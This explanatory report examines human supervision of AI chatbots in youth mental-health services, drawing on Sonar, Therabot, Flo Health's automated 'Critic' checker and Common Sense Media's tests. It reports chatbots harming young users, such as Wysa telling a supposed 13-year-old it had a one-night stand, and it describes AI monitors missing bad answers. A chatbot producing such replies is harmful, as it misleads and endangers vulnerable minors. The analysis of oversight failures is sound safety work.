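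A pupil's attempt to call a crisis hotline should not trigger an alert to the school. Wysa, a mental health app, has a youth version for schools and counselling services. Prothero reports that a school can receive an alert when a pupil clicks through to call a crisis hotline, depending on what the school has bought. Such an alert should produce few false alarms, because the pupil has acted and not just typed something ambiguous. But calling a hotline is one of the safest things a suicidal pupil can do, and a pupil who finds out about the alert may not click next time.

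### When to call the police

The best figures on police involvement come from software that monitors what pupils write, not from chatbots. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts over four years from the monitoring product Gaggle. Fortune (2025) reports that these alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's Baker Act. That is about one for every seven alerts. According to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025), critics say that offhand remarks often trigger such interventions, which can traumatise pupils.

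Some of those 72 pupils may be alive because of it. The total doesn't show how many needed a hospital, but forced admission was a fairly common result, and a school should know that before it sends alerts straight to officers. Phillips also called the police about her eighth-grader, and that ended well, but she relied on an evening of conversation with his mother as well as the alert.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told The Guardian that "it may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" in such cases. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, the company then had no written policy on which authorities it would call or how certain it would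 have to be. Bitdefender adds that it was unclear how contacting authorities would work outside the United States. A company may also not know where the teenager is and could send officers to the wrong address.

Calling emergency services makes sense when someone may die within hours and nobody closer can get there in time. If a girl writes that she has swallowed a box of paracetamol, she needs an ambulance, even if she begs the service not to tell anyone. If she instead writes that she sometimes wishes she were dead, a counsellor should speak to her that day, and a patrol car outside her house could make things worse. Schools can prepare for the cases in between by agreeing with a local mental health crisis team on who will visit a pupil's home at night, so that a counsellor who receives an alert can call someone other than the police.

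## How do staff supervise a chatbot's answers, and do they catch its mistakes?

Most wrong answers won't set off an alert, because alerts respond to signs of danger in what the young person types. A girl who gets bad advice about a missed pill may have typed nothing alarming. She probably won't complain either, because she can't tell that the advice is bad. Someone who knows enough to recognize the mistake has to read the answer to catch it.

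At Sonar, an American texting service for young people, a coach reads each AI-drafted message before sending it. In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot for adults, staff read every answer after it was sent. Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, had clinicians read thousands of answers while it tested whether software could pick out the ones they needed to see.

### A coach sends every message

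When a young person texts Sonar, software shows a coach some context from earlier conversations, suggests a reply and flags possible concerns. The coach can edit the suggestion or write a different reply, according to YPulse's *A human-AI texting service is attempting to fill the void*. The software can't send anything itself, so a coach must approve each reply before it goes out.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that Sonar's coaches are not licensed clinicians. They have at least a first degree in psychology, social work or a similar field, and they complete 40 to 60 hours of training, part of it spent shadowing clinicians. Sonar recruits some of them from crisis lines. Licensed clinicians watch the coaches' conversations live, step in when a case needs more experience, and read transcripts afterwards. Sonar therefore also uses live monitoring and after-the-fact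 review, but mainly to supervise its coaches.

The weak point in this supervision is the number of conversations each coach handles. YPulse reported in 2025 that Sonar monitored 15 to 25 chats at a time. Sonar has since told Common Sense Media that a coach has about 15 active threads on average, and may handle 30 or more within an hour at the busiest times, after school and on weekday evenings. There are long gaps between texts, so only some threads need attention at any moment, but a coach who handles 30 in an hour has an average of two minutes for each. In that time the coach has to read the new messages, recall who the pupil is, and decide whether the suggested reply is right. Two minutes is plenty if a pupil is nervous about an exam, but too little for a more complex problem, such as a girl whose boyfriend gets angry about condoms.

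Sonar says it adjusts staffing when there are more conversations or they become more serious, and that it doesn't try to maximise the number of chats per coach. The software saves time by summarising earlier conversations. But a coach who relies on the summary will miss anything it leaves out, and it might omit a detail such as a remark made three weeks ago about a boyfriend.

Prior approval also affects what a service can honestly tell its users. Akron Children's, an American hospital that offers Sonar to its teenage patients, assures families in *Sonar Wellbeing Coaching for Teens* that young people "are not talking to an AI chatbot". A person sends every message, but software may have written it. Drew Barvir, who founded Sonar, says in SecondMuse's *Meet Sonar* (2026) that the young people who helped design it were comfortable with technology playing a role, but wanted to know that a real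 person was there when a conversation turned serious. A coach who approves a draft after a five-second glance gives them less than they asked for. Sonar could show how often this happens by publishing the share of suggestions that coaches send unchanged and how long coaches spend on each one.

### Staff read every answer afterwards

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver therapy. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues tested it on 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave the chatbot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

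Therabot's answers went straight to participants. Trained staff then read every answer and contacted the participant if it was inappropriate, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Staff made 13 such corrections, for example because Therabot had given medical advice. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

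*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most rigorous "human-in-the-loop" approach it reviewed. The approach was thorough, but nobody approved answers before participants saw them. If Therabot gave bad advice about medication, the participant could act on it before staff got in touch. The method also requires everyone's contact details, which trial researchers have but an anonymous sexual-health service doesn't.

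Staff made only thirteen corrections across a large number of conversations. About 95% of the participants with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one answer in 2,000. That rate includes only the mistakes that staff noticed and thought worth a call. Some staff may have skimmed the conversations, and we can't tell from the trial's results how many bad answers they let through.

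The same figures give a rough estimate of the staff time needed. If reading an answer takes 20 seconds, 26,000 answers take about 144 hours. For 1,000 users who each wrote as much over eight weeks, a service would need about five full-time readers. A clinic might pay for that, at least for its patients at highest risk. A free app with a million users would need 5,000 readers. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that reviewing every interaction by hand is unlikely to work at scale.

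In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz explained the case for supervising a therapy chatbot closely: "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that without clinician oversight, generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis.

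### Flo Health tries an automated checker

If staff can't read every answer, one option is to have software pick out those most likely to be wrong. Flo Health tested this with a generative chatbot that answered women's questions about sexual well-being. McGee, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women*. They all work for Flo as employees or consultants, but they openly report the part that failed.

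The company first made the job easier by limiting the chatbot's scope. A team of 28, including four clinicians, chose sexual well-being as its subject because they thought it less risky than a subject like pregnancy. They barred the chatbot from diagnosing anyone or giving emergency advice, and offered it only to women who had already started the app's sexual wellness programme. They then wrote 28 medical rules for its answers and 16 rules about matters such as tone. Under one medical rule, the chatbot had to decline questions about conditions that the programme didn't cover. If a woman asked how doctors diagnose endometriosis, it was supposed to suggest that she speak to her healthcare provider, and even a correct explanation counted as a failure.

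The automated checker was a second language model, which the team called the Critic. It used the same rules as the chatbot but a different underlying model, to reduce the chance that both would make the same mistakes. For each rule, staff wrote three pairs of answers, one good and one bad in each pair, and explained what made them good or bad. They used two of the three pairs to train the checker.

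The team judged the checker by two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are bad, so low precision wastes the staff's time. *Recall* is the share of bad answers that the checker flags, so low recall means that bad answers get through. On invented cases, the checker reached 84% precision and 96% recall. At those rates, for every 100 bad answers, it would flag 96, miss four, and also flag about 18 good answers by mistake. The checker met the targets the team had set beforehand, which were more than 80% precision and at least 90% recall.

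The chatbot did well too. Clinicians assessed it on invented conversations, then five doctors tested it, using half of their test cases to try to make it fail. Finally, Flo released it to about 3% of eligible users.

| Test | Inaccurate answers | Potential minor harm | Potential significant harm | Potential considerable harm | Potential major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations | 8 of 820 (1.0%) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
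| Doctors' test cases | 6 of 360 (1.7%) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Real users | 47 of 5,195 (0.9%) | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Answers counted as inaccurate if they were false, incomplete, irrelevant or incoherent. Most of the 47 inaccurate answers had small factual errors, oversimplified explanations or unclear wording. Clinicians judged none of the answers likely to cause major harm, but 5,195 dialogues are too few to rule out a rate of such harmful answers above the team's limit of one in 5,000.

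The doctors' attempts to make the chatbot fail are more informative for a youth service than the averages. The doctors found that it sometimes overgeneralised about complicated relationships, didn't make clear when it was uncertain, and didn't emphasise professional help enough in borderline cases. A 16-year-old with an angry boyfriend could face all three problems at once. Flo's users were women who had chosen a sexual wellness programme, and the study didn't systematically record their backgrounds, so the chatbot's error rate may be different for teenagers.

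### Why the checker could not decide alone

During the release to real users, clinicians reviewed all the answers every day until they had read 5,000. The team had then planned to read mainly the answers that the checker flagged, those that users complained about, and those involving rules that the chatbot often broke. But when they compared the checker's flags with the clinicians' judgements, they found that the checker didn't consistently detect inaccurate or potentially unsafe answers, and concluded that it couldn't be the only basis for deciding what clinicians read.

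They learned this only because clinicians had also read the unflagged answers. If staff had read only the flagged answers from the first day, they would not have seen the bad answers the checker missed, and the checker would have looked as good as it had on the invented cases. A service may truthfully report that its staff review every flagged conversation and still not know how many bad answers get through.

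The checker probably did worse on real conversations because people had written the invented ones to illustrate particular rules. A bad answer in a training pair breaks one of those rules, but a slightly oversimplified answer to a real user's unexpected question may not break any. McGee and colleagues also suspect that the chatbot and the checker missed the same problems because both followed the same rules, even though they used different models. If the rules don't mention pressure from a partner, for example, the chatbot may overlook it and the checker may approve the answer.

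Bad answers are also much rarer in real use, so most flags can be false, as with crisis alerts. If half the invented cases had bad answers, the precision and recall figures imply that the checker wrongly flagged about 18% of the good ones. At that rate, it would flag about 930 of the 5,148 real dialogues that had no inaccuracy, along with 45 of the 47 that had one, so only about one flag in 22 would be right. Clinicians would still avoid four-fifths of their reading, but most of the answers they did read would be good. Some of those flags would concern tone, or an answer that didn't end with the follow-up question that Flo's rules required.

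Other services that rely on flags have the same gap in their evidence. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required them to contact the participant. The pilot showed that staff can keep up with a small number of alerts, but reviewing those alerts can't show whether anyone among the other 92% needed help.

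As a partial remedy, Flo planned for staff to read a random 5% of dialogues each week during routine use, up to 50, in addition to those that the checker or a user had flagged. A random sample includes answers that the checker passed, so it can reveal what the checker misses. However, the study ended before Flo put the plan into practice, and 50 is a small sample. At an error rate of 0.9%, staff reading 50 dialogues a week would find an inaccurate answer about once a fortnight. Only two of the 5,195 dialogues had the potential for significant harm, so staff would come across one about once a year.

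That would be true however many people used the chatbot. If the 3% of users in the test had around 5,200 dialogues, all the eligible users would have had about 173,000 over the same period. About 67 of those would have had the potential for significant harm, and random reading would have caught hardly any of them in time to help the user. Random reading is meant to estimate the error rate and find recurring faults.

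McGee and colleagues suggest choosing which conversations staff read based on the question as well as the answer. Software can easily identify a question about emergency contraception, even though it may struggle to identify a wrong answer to it. A youth service could have a nurse read every conversation on a few such topics within hours, regardless of how the checker rated the answers. McGee and colleagues also recommend using several checkers. This would help most if the checkers had different instructions, because three models that follow the same incomplete rules will probably miss the same mistakes.

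### Most chatbots had less supervision than this

Olisaeloka and colleagues searched for studies of generative chatbots built for mental health and found 21, published between 2023 and 2025. Most were for adults, and several recruited university students. The developers had usually tried to control what the chatbot wrote, for example by training it on therapy transcripts. Far fewer had arranged for people to monitor the chatbot once it was in use.

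The review names seven chatbots with some continuing human involvement, including Therabot. Clinicians in the English health service monitored conversations with Limbic Care, which patients used between group therapy sessions. Trained counsellors supervised the answers of VCounselor, a Chinese chatbot, as it gave them. Moderators checked flagged conversations with Clare and Emohaa. A therapist controlled an augmented-reality treatment for first responders with post-traumatic stress disorder. With the last, a peer-support chatbot for students, the researchers only stayed in contact with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

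Monitoring for adverse events, meaning harm or near-harm to users, was even rarer. Only the Therabot trial and a trial of the chatbot Woebot reported a formal process. Staff in the Woebot trial recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that approved of being hungover, but no serious harm. None of the 21 studies defined what would count as an adverse event for a generative chatbot. A report of no adverse events is weak evidence of safety if the researchers neither defined nor looked for them.

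These counts make the field look somewhat worse than it was. Some of the 21 were early prototypes or single-session experiments. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot, talked only to simulated users, so the test could show that it handled suicidal messages badly without putting anyone at risk. Other teams may have supervised their chatbots without writing about it. Five studies also reduced the danger by excluding people on the basis of suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. Therabot's staff still had to step in 15 times over safety. A chatbot open to any teenager with a phone can't screen its users like this, so it would probably need more supervision than the trial did.

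"Supervision" can also mean only that staff were able to look at the chatbot's conversations. In a pilot of group therapy for students, described in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor the chatbot's exchanges live and would receive an alert about harmful content. They received no alerts, which may mean that the chatbot produced nothing harmful or that the software failed to detect it. A log of which conversations the therapists opened, and for how long, would help to show whether harmful content could have gone unnoticed.

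### Testing the supervisors

None of the supervision described so far included a measure of how many mistakes the staff missed. To measure that, an experimenter has to know where the mistakes are, which is easiest if the experimenter adds them on purpose.

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Many American clinics let patients message their doctor through a website, and some now use AI to draft the replies. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual inaccuracy or an omission that could harm the patient. The doctors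 could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there.

For each of the four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors thought the drafts were safe, and 80% agreed that they made the work less mentally demanding.

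Of the 20 doctors, 35% to 45%, or seven to nine, sent a faulty draft untouched. Since 13 to 15 left the error in, around six must have edited the draft and still missed the error. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A service therefore can't judge how carefully its staff check drafts by how often they edit them. Sonar's coaches could rewrite half of the suggestions they receive and still let most of the serious mistakes through.

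The experiment was small, with only twenty doctors and four errors, and people may take less care when no real patient is waiting. All of the doctors worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. Replying to patients as a doctor is also a different job from texting a teenager as a youth worker. But doctors know far more medicine than wellbeing coaches do, so there is little reason to expect coaches to be better at spotting medical errors.

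Doctors in real clinics seem more sceptical of drafts than those in the experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts they were offered and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. They knew the patients and could ignore a bad draft. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment shows that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its mistakes.

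The time savings from drafts are also uncertain. The same review found them inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that drafts reduced their burden. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which found that correcting the AI's mistakes can take doctors extra time. A manager who expects drafts to double the number of chats each coach can handle may be counting on coaches not to check the drafts properly.

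### Automation bias and fatigue

Automation bias helps explain why trained people approve bad drafts. A reviewer only has to decide whether anything looks wrong, without working out what the reader needs as they would if they were writing the reply themselves. A fluent, friendly draft usually looks fine. Trusting a draft also seems more reasonable the more often earlier ones were right.

Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Suppose the draft reply to the girl who forgot her pill tells her to take it now and carry on as normal. This is correct if she missed one combined pill, but if she takes certain progestogen-only pills, she also needs to use condoms for two days. The nurse would have to ask which pill the girl takes if she were writing the answer from scratch, but to catch the mistake in a draft, she has to notice that nobody asked, with nothing on the screen to remind her.

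Risk labels can mislead staff, just as drafts can. When Common Sense Media tested Alongside, the school chatbot, its software marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None". A counsellor would probably have read the disclosure carefully if it had no label, but with this one she might have left it until the next day. Common Sense Media recommends that Alongside give any alert about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders a suitable risk level and let only a person lower it.

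Fatigue is a separate problem from automation bias, although it makes the bias worse. A tired nurse may not really read a draft, which is different from reading it and trusting it too much. Sonar told Common Sense Media that 77% of the young people who use it text late at night or early in the morning, so its coaches do much of their checking when people are least alert. Shorter night shifts would reduce tiredness, but rested coaches may still trust a draft too much after a week of correct ones.

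Better chatbots may make supervisors less attentive. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, four of the 18 drafts were wrong, compared with about one in 110 dialogues in Flo's release. A coach checking drafts at Flo's error rate might see one mistake in an evening and conclude from the 109 good answers that checking is a waste of time. Doctors missed about 70% of errors when errors were common, so supervisors may well miss a larger share when they are rare. Fewer mistakes would still reach young people, but mostly because the chatbot had improved, and managers might give the supervisor too much credit.

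### When clinicians disagree about the answer

People can say that a supervisor missed a mistake only if they agree on what the mistake was. That is simple for a wrong dose, but often not for a reply to a teenager who hints at trouble at home. The clinicians who helped calibrate SAFE-Teen disagreed fairly often, as did the child-safety experts Cha and colleagues interviewed.

Disagreement between clinicians affects how to read the error rates. Flo's 0.9% is the share of dialogues that its clinicians considered inaccurate, and a stricter group might have found twice as many problems. McGee and colleagues don't report how often two clinicians reached the same verdict on the same answer. Some of the checker's "misses" may also have been answers on which clinicians would have disagreed.

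Researchers often have several people judge the same answer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Two paediatricians judged each draft, and a third settled their disagreements. A youth service could do the same with a small sample of chatbot answers each month. Disagreements between reviewers would show where the service's rules need to be clearer.

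Tse and colleagues also found that when parents wrote from a teenager's account, GPT-4 identified that the writer wasn't the patient 76% of the time. In the other 24%, a draft might address a mother as if she were her daughter, a mistake that services for adults seldom have to worry about. The drafts revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases, so the usual result would be confusion rather than a breach of confidentiality. But a supervisor who checked only the medical facts would approve a draft that told a mother about her daughter's contraception, because the facts would be right. Supervisors of a youth service therefore need to consider who will read an answer as well as whether it is true.

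### Helping supervisors catch more

Common Sense Media considered Sonar's design the most protective of those it assessed, but still warned that coaches might come to approve suggestions without enough independent judgement. It proposed training coaches on common AI errors, rewarding them for catching bad suggestions and regularly reviewing the logs of what they approved, but it hasn't tested these measures. If a service praises coaches for quick replies but not for stopping bad drafts, they will learn to put speed ahead of checking.

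**Planted errors.** A service can run Biro and colleagues' experiment continuously on its own staff by occasionally showing a coach a draft with a known mistake. If she approves it, the software blocks the message, shows her the mistake and lets her write a proper reply. This gives her a reason to expect mistakes even when the chatbot rarely makes them.

Planting errors also lets the service estimate how many real mistakes get through. If a coach catches 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) and corrects 14 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors in total, and about six reached young people. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, including omissions, and clinicians agree beforehand that they are mistakes. A test also takes up a coach's time, so the software shouldn't plant errors in a conversation with someone in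 crisis. Sonar already runs weekly safety tests with its coaches, which would be a natural place to start.

**Limits on chats per person.** Halving a coach's load from 30 threads an hour to 15 would give her four minutes for each instead of two. It would also require twice as many coaches at the busiest times, or leave young people waiting longer for a reply. A limit based on seriousness would add less to staffing or waiting times. For example, a service could count a conversation about abuse as five ordinary ones, so that a coach handling one automatically receives fewer new chats. The chatbot service Alongside limits pupils' use instead, closing the chat once a pupil has sent more than 60 messages in three hours. This restricts how much one pupil relies on the chatbot, but does little to control how many pupils each member of staff has to watch.

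Sonar's licensed clinicians act as second readers when they watch conversations and go through transcripts. A second reader helps more if the two readers miss different errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors caught roughly 30% of the errors, so if one such reader checked 100 bad drafts, about 70 would get through. Adding an equally good reader whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would reduce that to about 49. But both readers are likely to miss errors in smoothly worded drafts, so the real figure would be between 49 and 70. The second reader may also check less carefully because the first has already approved the draft.

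Raising the first reader's catch rate from 30% to 60% would let through only 40% of mistakes, fewer than if a second reader who also catches 30% were added. A service with money for one improvement should probably give its coaches more time and training before it hires people to check their work. Second readers make more sense for a short list of dangerous topics, especially if their knowledge differs from the first reader's. A nurse and a youth worker reading the missed-pill conversation are less likely to overlook the same thing than two nurses are.

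A service could also hide the suggested reply when a conversation turns serious, and show it only after the coach has written her own. She would already have thought about the boyfriend, and the suggestion might remind her of something she forgot, such as asking which pill the girl takes. This gives up the time the draft was supposed to save, so it suits the few conversations each evening in which a mistake would matter most. It should be easy to test by randomly assigning coaches to see the draft before or after they write, and comparing how many planted errors reach the final message.

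## Does human involvement make these services safer or more effective?

A coach who catches more bad drafts is doing the job better, but that alone isn't evidence that young people come to less harm. Supporters of human involvement usually make two claims. The first is that staff prevent harm, for example by phoning the mother of a boy who has said he wants to die. The second is that young people recover better, or stay with a service longer, when a person is involved. These claims need different evidence, because a service could respond well in a crisis and still do nothing for ordinary low mood.

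### Simulated crises in five apps

The most direct evidence on harm comes from an assessment that Common Sense Media published in May 2026 with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford University's medical school. They tested five apps between January and April. Sonar and Alongside reach young people mainly through schools, while anyone could download Wysa, Earkick and Youper. Earkick and Youper disappeared from the app stores in April, so only the other three received ratings. Sonar's risk was rated "minimal", Alongside's "low" and that of Wysa's consumer app "unacceptable".

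The testers posed as young people aged 8 to 15 and exchanged more than 3,100 messages with the apps. They used one account per app, except on Alongside, where they used three, for users aged 8, 11 and 15. The conversations covered 13 conditions and problems, from anxiety to psychosis, and included everyday worries about school. In some, the testers revealed a problem gradually, or mentioned it and then took it back. Psychiatrists at Brainstorm reviewed all the transcripts.

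At Sonar, where a coach sends every message, the testers simulated symptoms of an eating disorder and of psychosis. Within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, a staff member had phoned the account's emergency contact and notified the school. The coach kept texting the supposed pupil and told them about the call. At Alongside, a person followed up with the guardian and the school after crises on all three accounts. In the most serious case, that person also began the report of suspected child abuse that American law requires. The assessment's summary gives the 15-minute figure for both services, but its detailed description gives a response time only for Sonar.

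Alongside's software was less reliable than the people overseeing it. It was weak on eating disorders and labeled a worrying disclosure "Risk Level: None." The summary describes that disclosure as suicidal thoughts, while a later passage calls it only clinically significant. Common Sense Media found that the AI in the school services missed warning signs much as the consumer apps did, and credited the school services' better ratings to the people positioned to catch what the AI missed.

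Nobody reads conversations in Wysa's consumer app as they happen. One tester told the app about vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, which repeated self-induced vomiting can cause. Wysa asked how the tester felt about the changes and suggested breathing exercises. It began its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative. Users who had said something suicidal could select "You misunderstood", and the conversation moved on.

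Alongside handles the same denial differently. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chatbot asks a pupil whether it has understood the danger correctly. If the pupil says no, one of the company's clinical staff reads the chat within 24 hours. A pupil who panics and takes back what they wrote therefore still gets a human reader, though up to a day is a long wait for someone in immediate danger.

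### Why the ratings can't isolate the effect of staff

Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, objected that the testers had used the free adult version instead of the youth product that Wysa sells to schools and similar services. She told Prothero that the free app is a self-help tool, not a crisis service, and strongly rejected any description of it as unsafe. But the company had fixed a fault the testers found, in which the app lost a safety plan a user had made earlier the same day.

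Her objection is reasonable as far as the comparison goes, since a self-help app and a school counselling service do different jobs. It is weaker as a defence of the app, because Wysa's own terms allow 13-year-olds to use it. The three services also differ in much more than their staffing:

| | Sonar | Alongside | Wysa's consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes to the young person | A coach, with suggestions from AI | A chatbot | A chatbot |
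| Who can use it | Young people whose school or healthcare provider offers it | Pupils whose school has bought it | Anyone who downloads it |
| Asks for the user's age | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can reach a parent or guardian | Yes | Yes | No, because users don't log in |
| Overall risk rating | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |

Adding counsellors to Wysa's consumer app would not have enabled them to phone a child's guardian, because they wouldn't have known who the child was. The phone calls at Sonar and Alongside depended on school records as well as staff. Some of Wysa's worst failures, however, could be fixed without staff. For example, during a game of "Never Have I Ever" with a supposed 13-year-old, the chatbot claimed to have had a one-night stand. The company could block such replies in software, provided it also asked users their age.

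The overall ratings are also partly circular as evidence that human involvement makes a service safer, because they reward human involvement itself. Common Sense Media scores products on eight principles, including whether a product keeps people "in the loop" and whether it fosters human contact. Sonar got the best possible rating on human contact because a person sends every message. The results of the simulated crises are better evidence.

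The assessment describes only five crises that led to a phone call or similar follow-up, two at Sonar and three at Alongside. A service that missed one crisis in three would still respond to five in a row about 13% of the time. The results show that staff can reach a guardian quickly, but not how often they would do so on a busy evening or during the school holidays. Common Sense Media's institute also gets part of its funding from industry, though it says companies have no influence over its tests or scores.

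A closer comparison would test Wysa's consumer app and its youth version with the same scripts. The same company makes both, and the youth version has human oversight and routes to clinical help. Even then, the youth version's parental consent rules and institutional setting could explain some of any difference in results.

Clinical trials provide little evidence about harm. Of the 12 youth trials that Orygen reviewed, only five reported whether participants had come to harm, such as worse distress or a visit to an emergency department. Three of the five found no such events, and in the other two they were about as common among participants who used the chatbot as among those who didn't. None of the 12 formally checked whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Staff didn't support users in any of the trials, so the results can't show whether staff would have prevented harm.

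### Pupils' distress after using Alongside

Alongside is one of the few services with both a human role and a published study of young people's outcomes. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, studied pupils aged 10 to 18 at five public schools in Texas and New Mexico in the first half of 2024. The pupils rated ten statements about distress, such as feeling edgy or nervous, when they signed up and again one and three months later. Total scores could range from 0 to 40. The analysis covered pupils who had used the chatbot at least once after their introductory session.

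Among the 43 pupils with complete scores at one month, average distress fell from 14.3 to 12.4, a small effect (r = 0.34). Among the 85 with complete scores at three months, it fell from 14.7 to 14.1, which could easily be due to chance. Ten of those 85 had improved enough to count as a reliable change, and nine had got worse by as much. Depression, anxiety and loneliness did not change significantly at either point, though hopelessness had fallen slightly at three months.

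The two results come largely from different pupils, so they don't establish that a benefit wore off. Only 26 pupils answered questionnaires all three times. The three-month questionnaire also coincided with state exams, which may have raised distress regardless of the app. Without a comparison group, we can't know how the same pupils would have felt without Alongside.

Pupils who started with high distress did better, with their average score falling from 21.0 to 17.7 over three months (r = 0.45, 42 pupils). But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who sign up during a bad week often feel better later without help. Most pupils also used the app very little, opening it about four times on average over the three months, so a large effect was unlikely.

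The study can't separate the effect of the staff from that of the chatbot, because every school had both. Staff involvement may also have affected the measurements. One of the ten statements was about self-harm, and a pupil who agreed with it had their name sent to the school. Some pupils who had learned this may have answered less honestly the second time, which would look like an improvement.

In one school, more than 36% of pupils screened positive for thoughts of self-harm. The counsellors couldn't cope with that many, so the team was hesitant to press for follow-up questionnaires. At that rate, screening just 100 pupils would identify more than 36, whereas the counsellor in Putnam County received 19 severe alerts in most of a school year.

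There is less evidence on Sonar. The company reports that its partner schools saw 33% fewer referrals to clinicians and 25% fewer disciplinary incidents, but Common Sense Media found no peer-reviewed study of the service. The fall in referrals could mean that coaches solved problems early, or that pupils who needed a clinician stayed with a coach instead.

### Trials of chatbots without staff

Many more people have taken part in trials of chatbots that work alone. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, most of them adolescents or adults aged 15 to 39, and combined results from 26 of the trials. Chatbots reduced mental distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups, which means about 64% of chatbot users ended up less distressed than the average person in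 the control group. The effect on health behaviours, such as smoking and sleep habits, was much smaller, at 0.11 standard deviations.

These figures probably overstate the chatbots' benefits. Their advantage in reducing distress was no longer significant when the control group got an active alternative, such as usual treatment. Feng and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. They judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias, often because participants dropped out or rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in. Only three trials explored generative methods, and because participants could be as old as 39, the results give little idea of how the chatbots would affect 13-year-olds.

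Feng and colleagues reviewed only chatbots that worked without human assistance, although many had a safety measure such as a crisis hotline number or access to a professional. Their review therefore suggests that a chatbot can give modest short-term relief without staff, but it can't show whether involving staff would increase that relief.

Orygen's results for young people were similar. Across 2,620 participants, chatbots appeared to reduce depression and anxiety compared with no treatment or a waiting list, but the benefit was unclear when the control group got a similar amount of attention. Chatbots did about as well as alternative treatments, including therapy from a person, though only four trials tested this for depression and two for anxiety. Those trials replaced the therapist with a chatbot, so they don't show what happens when a person works alongside one, which a service needs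 to know when deciding whether to hire staff.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials, mostly of adults, and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.39 smaller in trials with human assistance than in trials without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.24). It shrank to 0.03 after adjustment for each chatbot's purpose and the type of control group.

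This is weak evidence that human assistance makes no difference. Only four of the 19 comparisons between a chatbot and a control group included it, and it wasn't randomly assigned. The trials also differed in many other ways. At least two of the trials with human assistance were about Chinese students' anxiety about speaking English.

Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as assisted if a person introduced the chatbot or guided the user. This definition also leaves out most of what supervisors do, so they classed the Therabot trial as unassisted even though staff read every answer. Their coding seems inconsistent too. According to the text, 18 of the 26 studies had human support, but only seven are marked that way in the table of studies.

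### Online programmes with and without a guide

Better evidence comes from older online self-help programmes, which typically consist of lessons and exercises. Researchers have randomly assigned people to take the same kind of programme with or without a guide, usually someone who checks on their progress and answers questions. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, includes ten that made this comparison directly. Afterwards, symptoms were 0.26 standard deviations less severe in people with a guide (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.39), which means about 60% of them did better than the average person without one. The results were consistent across trials.

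This makes it plausible that a person would improve a chatbot's results too, but the benefit might be smaller because a chatbot can already do part of a guide's work, such as encouraging people and answering their questions, at any hour. The benefit might not be smaller if people keep going mainly because they don't want to let a real person down, since a chatbot may not have that effect.

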